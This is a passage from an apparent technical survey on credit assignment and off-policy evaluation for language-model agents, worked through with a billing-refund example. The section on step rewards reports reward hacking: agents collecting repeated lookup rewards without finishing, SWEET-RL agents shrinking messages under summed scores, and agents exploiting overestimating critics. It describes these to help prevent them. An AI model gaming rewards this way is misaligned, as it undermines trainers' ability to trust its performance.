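$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If V is correct, the average of the first two terms over everything that could happen next is Q(s_t, a_t), so the average TD error equals the advantage. In the refund example, a correct critic's estimate drops from 0.82 to 0.50 when the agent pays at once. The refund gets −0.32 immediately and keeps that credit even if the case ends well. A lucky ending produces a separate error of 1 − 0.50 = +0.50 at the step where the outcome becomes known. The two errors sum to +0.18, which is the credit a lucky refund gets under whole-run credit.

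The errors always add up this way, because each estimate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum of k errors is

$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l}=r_t+\dots+r_{t+k-1}+V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

With a small k, the credit depends heavily on the critic's estimates. With a large k, it depends on the real reward but also includes all the luck along the way. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average over every k with weights (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error δ_{t+l} appears in every sum with k greater than l, and the weights of those sums total λ^l, so the average simplifies to

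$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. The full version multiplies λ by a discount factor, which is 1 here.

Suppose the outcome of a refund becomes known ten steps later and the critic's estimate doesn't change in between. The last column shows a critic that has seen few refunds and wrongly predicts 0.80 after a refund instead of 0.50.

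| λ | Refund that succeeds | Refund that fails | Average, correct critic | Average, mistaken critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| 0.95 | −0.02 | −0.62 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.18 | −0.82 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

If the critic is correct, λ = 0 is the best choice because the credit contains no luck. With the mistaken critic, λ = 0 gives every hasty refund a credit of −0.02, a sixteenth of the true figure. More runs average out the luck at λ = 1, but the bias at λ = 0 remains unless the critic improves. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem for this reason.

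In tests on simulated robots, intermediate values of λ, roughly 0.9 to 0.99, usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly. A simulated two-legged robot learned to run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of real-time experience. The researchers thought a real robot could plausibly learn the same way if somebody could reset it and keep it from damaging itself. With a critic, an agent doesn't have to return to the middle of a run, but it still needs many runs to learn.

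### How a critic goes wrong

A trainer can fit the critic to the final rewards of finished runs, or fit each estimate to the reward plus the next estimate. The second method, temporal-difference learning, is less noisy and works on single recorded steps, but it spreads errors from later estimates to earlier ones. If the critic wrongly assigns a value of 0.80 to the state after a hasty refund, it learns a value of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88 for the opening state, instead of 0.82. This error about refunding reduces the credit for asking for the invoice from +0.08 to +0.02, and raises the credit for refunding from −0.32 to −0.08.

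Errors like this are most likely for the irreversible actions that an agent rarely takes. The critic needs about 100 hasty refunds to estimate the value after one with a standard error of 0.05, and around 50 of them will end badly. Collecting that many takes 500 runs at the agent's original rate, and 2,000 once the agent makes a hasty refund in only 5% of runs.

Even plentiful data may not be enough, as the near-random rankings of PPO's critic in the VinePPO tests showed.

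### Scoring whole turns

A message from an agent may contain dozens of tokens, and a critic that scores each token has to pass a late reward back through all of them. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) scores whole turns instead. One model estimates the value of the conversation so far, and another estimates the value of sending a particular message at that point. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the message's advantage, which REINFORCE applies to every token in the message. In the paper's worst-case analysis, a token-level critic's error in estimating the advantage is γ√L times as large, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message and γ is the discount per turn. With 64 tokens and γ = 0.95, the error is 7.6 times as large.

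ArCHer also reuses old runs, which PPO discards after each update. In Twenty Questions, where the agent guesses a hidden word, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. Such a reduction would matter a great deal to a company whose samples are real payments. But the agent was GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters, playing a word game against a simulated partner, so the reduction may be very different for a current agent.

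In the same work, Zhou and colleagues trained agents only on stored games. An agent that copied the stored play scored −16.8. An agent free to pursue whatever the critic rated highly scored −20, the score of an agent that never finds the word. An agent that imitated recorded messages, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, scored −14.1. Zhou and colleagues explain that critics often severely overestimate actions missing from the data, and an agent that optimizes against such a critic finds those actions.

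### Labels without extra continuations

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic that scores each action, mainly to help an agent choose among candidates. Labels for such critics usually come from sampled continuations, each of which requires running the environment again. AgentPRM instead computes labels from the original runs, using TD errors and GAE with λ = 0.95. The critic learns both the value of each action and the change in value from one action to the next, and it was less useful when it wasn't trained on the changes.

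On WebShop, labelling with continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM and reached 70.5% success in the widest search, compared with 76.0% for AgentPRM. On BabyAI, a grid-world game, it used 2.8 times as many tokens and scored 88.3, compared with 89.8 for AgentPRM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continuations because the researchers used hard labels, as Math-Shepherd did, which lose a lot of information.

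AgentPRM treats the change in value since the previous action as the advantage, which is correct only if the environment always responds the same way. Suppose 90% of customers send a usable invoice when asked and those cases all end well, while the others all fail. The agent's next action then gets +0.10 or −0.90, depending only on whether the customer sent a usable invoice. As with branching, this luck averages out over many customers.

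A bigger limitation is that most of the measured benefit comes from picking the best of up to 64 finished runs or searching over branches, and an agent can do neither once it has sent a refund. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back", so a poor action isn't simply wrong. An agent can't undo a bank payment that way. They also used the critic as a reward for PPO on two games, where the agent improved more steadily than with the other scorers.

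### A critic with the answer in hand

A critic works only during training, so the trainer can give it information that the agent will never have. In *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), agents wrote Python functions for a simulated collaborator who knew the detailed requirements. The agent could exchange up to ten messages with the collaborator, and ten hidden tests determined whether its code was correct. The critic received the reference solution along with the conversation.

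The critic learned from pairs of recorded runs on the same task. Training adjusted its turn scores so that their sum was higher for the better run of each pair. The agent then proposed sixteen messages at every turn, and the critic ranked them. Training made the agent more likely to produce messages from the top half and less likely to produce those from the bottom half. This second stage needed no new conversations.

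| Training method, 8-billion-parameter model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitate successful runs | 28.2% |
| Compare whole runs, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference solution, using the critic gave worse results than using no critic. With 3,000 recorded runs, the full method did worse than comparing whole runs, and it did better only with more runs.

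A critic's extra information can mislead an agent that has to act without it. Suppose half of customers are owed a refund, and a billing critic knows which ones. A hasty refund has an advantage of +0.08 for a customer who is owed the money and −0.72 for one who isn't, so the average is −0.32. But SWEET-RL keeps only the ranking of the proposals, and refunding ranks above asking in half of the cases and below it in the other half. These rankings cancel out, so the agent learns nothing about hasty refunds. A trainer who uses this kind of critic for serious mistakes should keep the size of the credit as well as its order.

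### Redistributing the final reward

Another approach divides the final reward among the steps of a run. *RUDDER* (2019) trains a network on finished runs to predict the final reward from the run so far, then rewards each step with the change in the prediction. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACE* that such methods give the delayed reward to the decisions that make the outcome predictable. *SPA-RL* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its progress estimator assigns a contribution to every step and is trained so that the contributions in a run add up to the final reward.

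For a well-predicted refund, the redistributed reward is again −0.32, followed by +0.50 or −0.50. Unlike temporal-difference learning, redistribution trains its predictor on complete outcomes, so a prediction error at one step doesn't carry over into the training target for the step before.

However, the step that makes an outcome predictable isn't always the step that caused it. Suppose the billing agent opens the wrong account at turn 3, but nothing in the conversation reveals this until turn 30. The prediction then falls from 0.82 to 0.30 at turn 30, so the agent's action at that turn gets −0.52 and the mistake at turn 3 gets no blame. A critic that reads only the conversation has the same weakness.

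TRACE avoids training a predictor. It takes a frozen copy of the starting model and measures, after each tool call, how probable that model finds the known correct answer. Let d_k be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer after k tool calls, plus a small constant. The value and the credit for the next call are

$$V_k=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

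A search that lowers d from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a credit of 0.69, while one that lowers it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets 0.02. A search may list a useful page that the agent opens only later, so TRACE averages each call's credit with that of the next two, with less weight on later calls. It then adds the result to GRPO's whole-run credit.

Tao and colleagues trained research agents on chains of documents and tested them on four sets of hard search questions. TRACE averaged 34.0 and GRPO 29.5 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 38.1 and 32.5 with a 30-billion-parameter model. TRACE takes extra compute because the frozen model scores every point between tool calls, but this scoring needs no new runs. Each score in their further tests comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

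Those tests also show that step credit can easily outweigh the final result. On BrowseComp-Plus, one of the four sets, the smaller model scored 35.6% with the best weight on step credit but 31.1% with the largest weight, barely above GRPO's 30.0%. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered the score to 28.9%.

TRACE needs a short answer that the trainer already knows, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Its step credit also measures the information a step reveals rather than the step's consequences. If the known answer is the amount the company owes, opening the invoice earns credit because it reveals that amount. A hasty refund reveals nothing, so its step credit is about zero however much money it wastes, and only the whole-run part of the credit can penalize it.

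### Judges and rubrics

A language model can also act as a judge, reading the run and scoring each step without any special training. This takes one model call per step, so eight runs of sixty turns require 480 calls. Zhang examined 42 credit methods in detail and found that 32 of them explicitly address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. Judges are a natural way to check these steps, but they assess how a step reads, so they may give a high score to a polite message confirming an instant refund even if sending it was a mistake.

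In the SWEET-RL experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge was given the reference solution and compared possible messages. Choosing the messages it preferred helped the agent somewhat, but much less than choosing with the trained critic. Zhou and colleagues found that length and formatting easily distracted the judge from whether a message helped with the task. A larger judge would probably be harder to distract, but it would still need evidence about what happened after the refund, which the text of the run may not contain.

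*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only once per benchmark, before training starts. GPT-5.6 Sol writes fifteen yes-or-no checks, which ordinary code then applies to every step. Five test for new evidence, such as a product detail the customer asked about, five for completed parts of the task, and five for invalid actions, such as a rejected command. The same fifteen checks are used for every task in a benchmark, with details filled in from each instruction.

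The step reward has two parts. The first adds or subtracts reward every time a check applies. The second, which has 80% of the weight, adds reward only the first time a run satisfies a positive check. TRCA adds these step rewards to the final reward, compares steps taken in similar states, as GiGPO does, and adds whole-run credit.

The case for such checks is strongest early in training. When the researchers sampled runs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success for GRPO to learn from. They judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs still carried a useful signal, but they counted actions whose only merit was that they executed properly, as a hasty refund would.

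| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 77.9% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 51.5% | 71.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 68.7% | 75.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

TRCA's lead over GRPO is large, but its lead over GraphGPO, which needs no rubric, is at most 3.5 points. PPO's lower scores in the table don't reliably show that its learned critic is worse than no critic, because they are identical to those Feng and colleagues published a year earlier, while the GRPO scores are higher than theirs. In that earlier comparison, PPO beat GRPO on both tests with the larger model.

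How well a rubric handles irreversible actions depends on what its author anticipated. In WebShop, TRCA checks for invalid actions such as premature purchases. A billing rubric with a similar check would penalize an agent for paying a refund before seeing the invoice. Without that check, the rubric could count "payment accepted" as a completed part of the task and reward it.

### Collecting step rewards without finishing

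Step rewards change what the agent gains from a run. Suppose a billing agent earns 1 for a correct ending and 0.05 for every useful-looking account lookup. Thirty lookups earn 1.5, so an agent that keeps looking and never resolves the complaint earns more than one that resolves it quickly. In a well-known early case, a learner on a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

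Language-model agents run into related problems. SWEET-RL's critic scores a message by averaging over its tokens. When the researchers used the sum instead, the agent wrote shorter and shorter messages, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. Searching more widely with a faulty scorer can also lower the success rate. In one comparison in AgentPRM, Xi and colleagues used a scorer trained only on final outcomes to guide a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop. Widening the search from two retained points with two candidates each to eight retained points with eight candidates each lowered the success rate from 19.5% to 8.0%. They suggest that false positives or reward hacking may explain such declines.

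Potential-based shaping prevents the circling. The trainer chooses a function Φ that rates states and changes the reward of each step to

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

An agent that leaves a state and returns to it gains nothing from the added terms. If Φ is zero in every final state, the added terms sum to −Φ(s_0) over the run, whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Schulman and colleagues show that it also leaves every advantage unchanged, and that if Φ is the critic's estimate, the shaped reward is the TD error. GAE is therefore a sum of shaped rewards, with less weight on later ones.

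The guarantee applies to the full sum of rewards. If the trainer uses only the next shaped reward as credit, the result depends on Φ being right, as with the mistaken critic at λ = 0. Shaping also preserves any fault in the final reward. If that reward includes no penalty for wrongful payments, the best policy after shaping can still make them.

TRCA and TRACE each provide part of this protection. TRCA's first-time rewards have a fixed maximum for the whole run, so repetition can't inflate them. But their total doesn't return to zero at the end, so a run that satisfies every check and then fails still keeps those rewards. The other part of TRCA's reward can reward the same observation repeatedly. Dropping that part removes the loophole but lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%. In TRACE, the credits for single tool calls add up to the difference between the final and starting values,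 so padding a run with useless searches adds nothing to the total. Averaging over later calls makes that sum less exact.

*Stop Summation* (2025) introduced PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that values each step by the lowest score among that step and those after it, instead of by their sum. For example, a judge might score a careful billing run 0.9 for each of three steps, and a hasty run 0.9 for opening the account, 0.2 for the refund and 0.95 for each of three friendly messages. The sums are 2.7 and 3.95, so the hasty run scores higher. The minimums are 0.9 and 0.2, so the careful run scores higher, and adding friendly messages cannot raise the hasty run's minimum.

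The minimum suits irreversible actions, since one bad payment can decide a case. It is too strict when the agent can recover, because a wrong click followed by "back" would lower the value of every step up to the click. It also only works if the judge notices the bad step. If the judge gives the refund 0.9 because it reads well, the hasty run's minimum is 0.9 too. An agent that opens the account and then stops also keeps a minimum of 0.9, so the trainer still has to reward finishing the task.

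## Estimating credit from logged actions

A company that has handled billing complaints for years has a log of thousands of finished cases. It can't return to those cases and try other actions, as a trainer can from a restored state. But it can use the log to estimate how a different policy would have done, because some of the cases contain the actions that policy would have chosen. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it critical where running the new policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

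### Reweighting old cases

Write b for the policy that produced the log and π for the new policy. For a single decision, the value of the new policy is

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)=\sum_a b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,Q(a)=\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,R\right]$$

Multiplying and dividing by b(a) in the middle step turns the value into an average over logged cases. This method, called importance weighting, gives each logged reward R a weight of π(a)/b(a), so a case counts for more if the new policy would take its action more often.

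Suppose a new billing policy refunds at once in 5% of cases instead of 20%, and otherwise requests the invoice. Each logged request gets a weight of 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875, and each logged refund gets 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. In a hundred average logged cases, 72 requests and 10 refunds end correctly, so the new policy's estimated success rate is (72 × 1.1875 + 10 × 0.25)/100 = 0.88. This estimate, made without running the new policy, equals the true rate of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88.

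The same calculation gives credit for each action. For a policy that always refunds at once, the weights are 5 for refunds and 0 for requests, so the estimated value is 10 × 5/100 = 0.50. For a policy that always asks, the estimated value is 72 × 1.25/100 = 0.90. Subtracting the log's average reward of 0.82 gives the same credit as before, −0.32 for refunding and +0.08 for asking.

In a longer run, the weights of the separate decisions multiply:

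$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Precup, Sutton and Singh worked out how to use such weights in reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). The probabilities of the customer's and the bank's responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the trainer doesn't have to model the customer or the bank. This is the main advantage over simulators and world models.

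### The cost of length

The weights average 1, but in long runs most are close to zero and a few are very large. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of logged runs by the mean squared weight to estimate how many runs of the new policy would be as informative as the log. If every decision in a run is like the refund choice, the mean squared weight is 1.14 for one decision and is multiplied by 1.14 for each further decision.

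| Decisions per run | Mean squared weight | What a million logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | About 877,000 runs |
| 20 | About 14 | About 72,000 runs |
| 100 | About 500,000 | About 2 runs |

With 100 decisions, a typical logged run contains 20 refunds and has a weight below one millionth. A typical run of the new policy would contain five refunds. Only about one in 50,000 logged runs contain five or fewer, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those rare runs.

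Precup and colleagues reduced the problem with per-decision weighting. A reward at step 3 can't depend on a decision at step 40, so they multiplied each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run, but not when an agent gets a single reward at the end, because every decision comes before that reward.

Credit under the old policy is much easier to estimate. To estimate how good a refund at turn 30 was, assuming the agent then carries on as it did in the log, the trainer needs to weight only the refund itself. But the result goes out of date as the agent changes. Once the agent refunds only 5% of the time, the value of the opening state is 0.88, and the advantages become +0.02 for asking and −0.38 for refunding.

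Another remedy is to divide the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. Suppose a log of ten cases contains nine successes and, by chance, no refunds. The plain estimate for the new billing policy is then 9 × 1.1875/10 = 1.07, which is impossible for a success rate. The normalized estimate is 0.90. Normalizing introduces a bias, but the bias shrinks as the log grows and is usually smaller than the reduction in noise.

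### Adding a critic

Doubly robust estimation starts from a critic's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it. For one decision, each logged case contributes

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,\hat Q(a')+\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\big(R-\hat Q(a)\big)$$

The mistaken critic predicts 0.80 after a hasty refund, so the first term is 0.80 for a policy that always refunds. The logged refunds succeed only half the time, so the second term averages 0.2 × 5 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −0.30, and the total is the correct 0.50. If the critic is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero for each action, so the wrong weights add no bias. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the critic or the weights are right.

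Jiang and Li extended the method from single decisions to sequences by applying the correction at every step. Its main benefit is less noise. For the policy that refunds 5% of the time, a perfect critic lowers the standard error from 0.050 to 0.032 with 100 logged cases. The critic removes the noise from the choice of actions but not the noise from what happens afterward, which the multiplied weights still magnify in a long run. Jiang and Li also proved that no unbiased estimator can reduce this remaining noise in the hardest case, where the state is the entire history, as in a conversation.

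The correction can disappear when the old and new policies overlap little. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show that when most weights are close to zero, a doubly robust estimate usually keeps the critic's error, and an occasional huge weight makes it very noisy. They propose giving more weight to logged answers that are similar in meaning to the new model's answers. In one test, they used people's judgments of other models' answers to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to its opponents'. The average error was 0.41 with importance weighting, 0.09 with the doubly robust estimate and 0.05 with their method. The test covered only single answers, and they leave longer interactions to future work.

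Trainers can also cap the weights. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) caps each token's ratio at 2, which prevents a few tokens from dominating an update. Capping introduces a bias that more data can't remove. For example, capping the weight of 5 in the always-refund estimate at 2 lowers the estimated success rate from 0.50 to 0.20. PPO also clips ratios, but *EPIC* (2026) explains that it does so to keep any one update from changing the policy too much.

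### Slightly old runs in language-model training

A mild form of this problem already arises in most language-model training. The trainer collects a batch of runs and divides it into several updates, so by the last update the model has changed from the one that produced the runs. PPO and GRPO correct for the change by multiplying each token's credit by the ratio of that token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced the runs.

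That correction is incomplete because a token's own ratio accounts for how likely the new model is to write the token at that point, but not for how likely it is to reach that point. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact correction, which multiplies each token's ratio by the ratios of all earlier tokens. This product has the same difficulty with length. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 3% and vary independently, the product's variance after 10,000 tokens is about 8,100.

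Cai and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the ratios, whose variance shrinks as runs get longer. Their models averaged up to 48% higher scores than GRPO on mathematics and up to 12% higher on programming, and training stayed stable where GRPO collapsed. But the geometric mean is not the weight the derivation calls for. The typical 100-decision billing run has an exact weight below a millionth but a geometric mean of 0.87. The geometric mean is useful for keeping training stable, but it gives a poor estimate of what a very different policy would have earned.

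*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that take many turns. The paper first examines how ordinary PPO failed while a 7-billion-parameter model was learning to answer questions with a search tool. Shortly before step 250, the ratios became erratic for tokens that only mark the output format. The model then increasingly broke the format, fewer of its tool calls worked, and its success rate collapsed.

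The SORL method has two parts. The first, used only in the PPO version, gives every token in a turn the geometric mean of that turn's token ratios, because the whole turn acts on the environment. This cut the size of the updates by several orders of magnitude but left occasional spikes. The second part, used in both the PPO and GRPO versions, measures how much of an update clipping removed and, when that amount is large, shrinks the rest of the update in proportion, so a batch that fits the current model badly changes it less.

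On five sets of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the GRPO version of SORL averaged 55.3%, and one trained with the PPO version averaged 53.9%. The best checkpoint from Search-R1, an existing way to train search agents, averaged 46.1%. Halfway through training, the PPO version and Search-R1 were almost level, at 45.1% and 44.6%, so most of the later gap came from continuing to train without a collapse. SORL doesn't change how PPO or GRPO estimates advantages. Its runs come from recent versions of the same model, so the results support reusing slightly old runs, which is much easier than learning from another policy's log.

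### When the log hides the reason

Importance weights correct for how often the old policy took each action, but not for unrecorded causes that affect both the action and the outcome. The estimates are right only if there are no such causes and the log has overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation.

Zhang's log with the hidden account flag shows how much an unrecorded cause can distort credit estimates. Half of the accounts carry the flag. The table also includes the results of the actions nobody took, which are missing from the log.

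| Account | What the log contains | First possible world | Second possible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Refund, ended well | Asking would have ended badly | Asking would have ended well |
| Unflagged | Request, ended well | Refunding would have ended well | Refunding would have ended badly |
| Effect of refunding instead of asking | | +1/2 | −1/2 |

Comparing the logged success rates gives an effect of exactly zero, which is wrong in both worlds. Every logged case ended well, so the usual error bars around that zero have no width and don't reveal the error. A doubly robust estimate has the same problem, because its critic is trained on the same cases. Without further assumptions, the log only limits the effect to between −1/2 and +1/2.

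Real logs contain less extreme versions of this. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes hospital treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition can both delay the antibiotics and make the patient more likely to die, so the delay can look more harmful in the records than it is. The paper also shows that even slight hidden influences can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if hidden information makes each ratio wrong by 5%, the weight of a 100-decision run can be wrong by a factor of about 130.

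Hidden information is easier to handle when it affects only one decision, such as an expert's first choice before standard procedures take over. An analyst can then assume a limit on its influence and calculate the worst case. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) estimates the range of possible values under this kind of assumption for runs without a fixed end. More data brings the estimate closer to the true range, but doesn't narrow that range to one number.

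Credit is easier to estimate from a language-model agent's logs than from a doctor's records, because the agent's software can record everything it read and the probability of each token it wrote. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that every sampled action amounts to a small randomized experiment if the record is complete and the environment is reproducible. The proof fails if the software shortens the agent's context without logging what it dropped. It also doesn't apply to steps where the agent always does the same thing.

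Even valid experiments can be too small. He et al. ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in a coding agent's work, which took 12.7 hours, and the effects of single steps were still too weak to locate reliably. Many agent logs don't contain a valid experiment at all. *agent-risk* (2026), which presents a way to assess changes to agents, acknowledges that its logs lack the randomized choices that weighting methods rely on.

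### Why irreversible actions are the hard case

Logs, like the recordings used to train world models, contain few irreversible actions because careful operators seldom take them, so overlap is weakest for these actions. The careful staff in the earlier example refunded at once in only 20 of 10,000 complaints. To estimate the success rate of a policy of refunding at once, each of those 20 cases needs a weight of 500, so one more success by chance among them raises the estimate by 0.05. If the staff had never refunded at once, the estimate would come entirely from the critic's guess.

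The few exceptions also likely happened for reasons the log doesn't record. Suppose the staff refunded at once only after a colleague had confirmed the double charge by phone, and 95% of those refunds ended well. The estimated advantage of hasty refunds over the staff's usual behaviour would then be about +0.05. But if an agent refunded everyone at once, its success rate would be 50%, so the true advantage is −0.40. The assumptions of overlap and no hidden causes therefore tend to fail together, and a longer log of the same careful behaviour fixes neither problem.

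*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related result for agents that plan with a world model. No matter how many runs the agent completes, it may be impossible to tell from them how much of its lost reward comes from the world model and how much from the planning. This can happen even if the world model is perfect for everything the agent did, because the uncertainty is about actions it never tried.

Some methods avoid importance weights by using a model to predict outcomes the log doesn't contain. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a world model on runs from an unknown policy and simulates the new policy inside it. This removes the exploding weights, but the world model's only evidence about hasty refunds is still what the log contains.

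### Randomizing on purpose

The direct solution is to take the rare action occasionally, at random, and record its probability. Stripe, an online payments company, did this with suspected card fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, explains that blocking suspicious payments prevents the company from learning which were fraudulent. The simplest version of Stripe's remedy lets through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and gives each a weight of 20. In Manapat's example, 4,000 of 5,000 such payments are fraudulent, so the model is catching about 80,000 cases of fraud.

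Stripe then varied the probability, letting through more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few that were almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a budget, such as $10,000 a month for fraud that the company knowingly accepts. Varying the probability saved money but made the estimates less stable. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through has a weight of 10,000, so the company's accuracy figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Repeated attempts by one fraudster also aren't independent, so Manapat recommends randomizing whole checkout sessions instead of single payments.

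A billing company could have its agent refund a random 1% of complaints immediately, without asking for the invoice. Over 10,000 complaints, this would produce about 100 immediate refunds and a standard error of 0.05 for their success rate. About 50 of those cases would end badly, compared with 10 if the agent had asked for the invoice. The experiment would therefore cause about 40 extra mistakes, some of which would harm customers who never agreed to take part.

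Randomizing an agent's actions is easiest to defend when the company running it doesn't know which action is better, the possible loss is small, and the company can compensate whoever bears it. None of these conditions holds for disclosing medical records or deleting the only copy of a file. Randomized trials can also miss rare disasters. If an action causes a catastrophe once in a thousand uses, there is a 90% chance that a hundred uses will include none, and the action will look safer than it is.

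A trainer can learn more from a small randomized experiment by combining it with ordinary logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies reward models that learn from both such an experiment and a log with hidden causes. The experiment supplies the doubly robust correction, so the result doesn't depend on the log being free of hidden causes. However, the experiment must still include every action of interest.

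The trainer can also randomize whether an action is reviewed, which is less dangerous than randomizing the action itself. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent operated a simulated phone. Each tool call the agent proposed had an equal chance of being executed directly or sent to a second model for review. For calls involving time and calculations, review raised the task score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 3.8. The estimates were less precise for tools that the agent seldom proposed, so rare actions remain hard to study. For a billing agent, this design would measure the value of reviewing hasty refunds but not the credit for the refunds themselves, since the agent would still choose which customers to offer one.

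## Hindsight and counterfactual estimates from finished runs

The record of a finished run includes the outcome, which the agent didn't know when it acted. Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability of an action before the outcome is known with its probability given the outcome. The billing agent refunds at once in 20% of all cases but in only 12.2% of the successful ones, so refunding at once must lower the chance of success. The trainer can calculate this without returning to an earlier state.

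### From two probabilities to an advantage

The method comes from *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019). Write Z for the final reward of a run, and h(a | s, z) for the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run ended with reward z. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}$$

The right-hand side measures how much the action raised the chance of that ending. The value of the state is the average of z under P(z | s), and Bayes' rule lets the trainer rewrite it as an average over runs that took action a:

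$$V(s)=\sum_z z\,P(z\mid s)=\sum_z z\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\,P(z\mid s,a)$$

Since Q(s, a) is the average of z under P(z | s, a), subtracting V(s) gives

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right)Z\;\middle|\;s,a\right]$$

On average, 82 of every 100 refund requests end well, 72 after the agent asks for the invoice and 10 after it refunds immediately.

| Action | Share of choices | Share of successes | Credit if the case ends well | Credit if it ends badly | Average credit |
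|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the invoice | 80% | 87.8% | +0.09 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Refund at once | 20% | 12.2% | −0.64 | 0 | −0.32 |

The average credit for each action exactly equals its advantage. The lucky refund, which gets +0.18 under whole-run credit, now gets −0.64, so it no longer pushes the agent towards more hasty refunds. The credit is also less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for refunds and 0.03 for requests, compared with 0.50 and 0.30 under whole-run credit.

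Only the averages have a meaning that doesn't depend on the scoring scale, so the −0.64 doesn't show how good one particular refund was. If the trainer scored successes as 0 and failures as −1, the lucky refund would get no credit and the failed refund would get −0.64, but the averages would stay the same.

The table also assumes that the trainer knows h exactly. If the trainer estimates h by counting actions in the same runs, the average credit for refunds equals their observed success rate minus the overall success rate, which plain averaging already gives. Hindsight adds information only if h comes from a model that applies what it has learned from similar states. Such a model can be trained with ordinary supervised learning to predict the agent's action from the state and the final reward. But small errors in its estimate of h matter. If the model estimates that refunds make up 15% of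 successes instead of 12.2%, their average credit shrinks to −0.17, and at 25% it becomes +0.10.

Hidden common causes also distort the formula's results. In the earlier log with the hidden account flag, refunds make up half of the choices and half of the successes, so the formula gives them zero credit in both possible worlds.

A second version of the method conditions on a later state instead of the final reward. It multiplies each later reward by the ratio of h to π for the state in which that reward arrived. If a state was equally likely whichever action the agent took, the ratio is 1 and the reward there adds nothing to the advantage. This version can also use a run that began with one action to update the values of the other actions.

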